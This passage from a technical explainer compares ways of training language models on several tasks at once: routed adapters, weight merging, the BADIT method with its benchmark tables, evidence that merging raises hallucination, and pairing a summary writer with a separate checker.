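Here $W$ is the original weight matrix, $A_k B_k$ is adapter $k$ and $\alpha_k(x)$ is its share. If the router sends summaries and fact-checks to different adapters, their gradients no longer update the same adapter weights. In practice the separation is incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a routed model on 15 tasks one at a time and found that many tasks used the same experts.

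Merging trains a complete model or adapter for each task and combines them afterwards. If $\theta_0$ holds the original weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after training on task $t$, a common method is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t (\theta_t - \theta_0)$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$, and with two tasks, $\lambda = 1/2$ gives a plain average. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), merging can work because separately trained models are often connected by a path of weights along which the loss stays low.

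But averaging separately trained weights can miss a solution that joint training finds. In the earlier example with two trainable weights, training starts at $(0, 1)$ with both losses at 0.5. Training on task 1 alone leads to $(-0.3, 0.9)$, and training on task 2 alone leads to $(0.4, 0.8)$. At their average, $(0.05, 0.85)$, loss 2 is 0.28 but loss 1 is still 0.5, whereas joint training brought both to zero. More elaborate methods discard or rescale some of the weight changes before combining them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most tests have used fairly small models, so it is unclear how well these methods work on large ones.

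### BADIT

Because tasks share so many active weights, Wang, Li and colleagues chose not to separate the weights by task. Their method, BADIT (May 2026), separates groups of weights that they interpret as the model's basic abilities, each of which several tasks might use. It works as follows:

1. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row, and ranks them by size. The technique is called singular value decomposition.
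2. It takes the 32 largest pieces and divides them into eight groups of four. Each group becomes an adapter, and the rest of the matrix stays fixed.
3. It trains the adapters on all the tasks, with a router that activates four of them for each token.
4. During training it computes the gradient of every piece and regroups the pieces, so that those with similar gradient directions share an adapter and different adapters have gradients roughly at right angles.

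For example, suppose four pieces have gradients at angles of 10, 20, 100 and 110 degrees. BADIT would put the first two in one adapter and the last two in another. The average directions of the two pairs, 15 and 105 degrees, are then at right angles.

Unlike an ordinary adapter, BADIT retrains the largest parts of the original matrix. In the experiments, gradients of different adapters stayed close to 90 degrees apart, and those within an adapter were about 60 degrees apart. But these angles compare adapters rather than tasks, so two tasks that use the same adapter could still pull it in opposite directions.

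The researchers compared BADIT with five baselines on six models and repeated each run five times. Two baselines, ordinary LoRA and PiSSA, use a single adapter. PiSSA starts from the largest pieces of the matrix but doesn't divide them up. Of the other three, OLoRA keeps the adapters for different tasks at right angles, LoRAMoE uses routed adapters, and GainLoRA learns how much each task's adapter should contribute.

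BADIT's reported average gain over GainLoRA is 2.68 points, but that figure is for training on the tasks in sequence. When the tasks were mixed, the average gain was 2.1 points over GainLoRA and 1.9 over both an ordinary adapter and LoRAMoE, which has the same number and size of adapters as BADIT. BADIT scored highest in all six models, so the improvement is probably real.

For a developer deciding whether to train jointly at all, separate training is a more useful comparison. The researchers report how far each joint score is above or below the score from training on each task alone with the same method. Subtracting that difference from the joint score gives the separate scores:

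| Model | Ordinary adapters, separate | Ordinary adapter, joint | BADIT, separate | BADIT, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.9 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.6 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 50.3 | 50.1 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 56.5 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.6 |

With BADIT, joint training beat separate training on every model, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. This is the clearest sign in these results that a training method can turn negative transfer into a small benefit. But a jointly trained BADIT model was only 0.7 points better on average than a set of ordinary adapters trained separately, and on Qwen3-8B it was no better. On the two 8-billion-weight models, separately trained adapters of other kinds did slightly better than joint BADIT.

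Both new steps raised BADIT's score. On Qwen3-8B with mixed training, it scored 55.9, compared with 54.9 without the regrouping, 55.0 without the initial split and 54.6 without either. Training with BADIT took about 1.2 times as long as with LoRAMoE and 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary adapter.

These averages combine overlap with a reference text and accuracy on sentiment tasks, so they don't measure hallucination. The researchers give results for each task in two pairs of sequential runs, which compare BADIT with LoRAMoE. BADIT had the higher overall average in both, but its average over the three summarising tasks was lower, at 22.1 against 22.7 on Qwen3-8B and 17.5 against 23.8 on Gemma2-9B. Most of the larger difference comes from the small SAMSum test set, so it could be due to chance. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a higher overall average means better summaries.

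### Which remedies have faced a test on hallucination

Merging has had the most direct test, and it increased hallucination. In *MergeHEIR*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) took four specialised versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, and merged them in eight ways. The versions specialised in charts, geometry, reading text in images and general questions. In the models with 3 billion weights, the hallucination rate on image descriptions rose from an average of 33.5 percent in the specialists to 54.4 percent after merging. In those with 7 billion, it rose from 20.8 to 25.4 percent. All the merged models did worse than the specialists' average.

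The specialists shared the part of the network that processes images and differed only in the language part. The researchers therefore suspect that merging disrupts how the model uses image information. A summariser could have a similar problem with its source document, though nobody appears to have tested this. The much smaller rise in the larger model is encouraging, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

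They then trained the merged models to prefer accurate descriptions to hallucinated ones. To protect the specialised skills, they limited the changes to directions that the inputs for those skills hardly use. In one 3-billion-weight model, the hallucination rate fell from 59.2 to 20.9 percent, while the average score on the specialised tasks stayed at about 61. This shows that the damage can be repaired. The final rate is well below that of the original specialists, but this doesn't show that merging is harmless, because the specialists had no such training against hallucination.

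The closest test of gradient methods is on medical reports. In *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write X-ray reports and also learn clinical tasks, such as classifying diseases. They found that the gradients for writing and for the clinical tasks conflicted 53.8 percent of the time. Their method finds a direction that helps the worst-off task, restores or increases the step length, and blends the result with the ordinary joint gradient.

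Across eight systems, clinical accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 percent on one dataset and 1.9 percent on another, apparently in percentage points. In one system, precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, rose from 38.2 to 42.4 percent. Recall also rose, so the system had not simply learned to report less. This is promising because combining writing with clinical judgement resembles combining writing with checking. But these are specialised image-to-text systems, and the comparison is with preset task weights. The method can also make training updates larger, so better-tuned weights and learning rates might account for some of the gain.

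Among the data remedies, Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested mixing on faithfulness and found that it did much less harm than training in sequence. *GRAIT* (2025) aims to reduce hallucination by applying gradient dot products to refusal training. ReSet and loss masking have also been tested on hallucination, but they change which outputs a model learns from, not how tasks combine. The evidence here on adaptive task weights, ordinary projection and routed adapters covers only accuracy, overlap or translation quality.

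### A separate writer and checker

A developer can also avoid the conflict by training one model to write summaries and another to check them. The two can be adapters on the same base model. Each can have its own data, learning rate and stopping point, and the developer can replace one without retraining the other.

The benefit depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose 10 of every 100 summaries contain an unsupported claim, and the checker flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the faithful ones. It would flag 8 unfaithful summaries and 4 or 5 faithful ones, leaving 87 or 88, of which 2 (2.3 percent) would be unfaithful. Joint training would have to cut the writer's error rate from 10 to 2.3 percent to match that. None of the experiments comparing joint with separate training has shown a gain of that size on faithfulness.

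The comparison isn't entirely fair to joint training, because a joint model could also check its own summaries before showing them. Separate models also have drawbacks. The checker has to process the document again, which takes time and computing power, and someone has to decide whether to revise, withhold or review the summaries it flags. If both adapters share a base model, they may also make errors on the same passages. A checker built on a different model might catch more of those errors, but would need more memory.

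Using separate weights for the writer and the checker loses any gain from a shared representation of what the source supports. The writer can still get some of the benefit of checking, because a separate checker can also guide its training, as in the earlier experiments on clinical summaries and maths.
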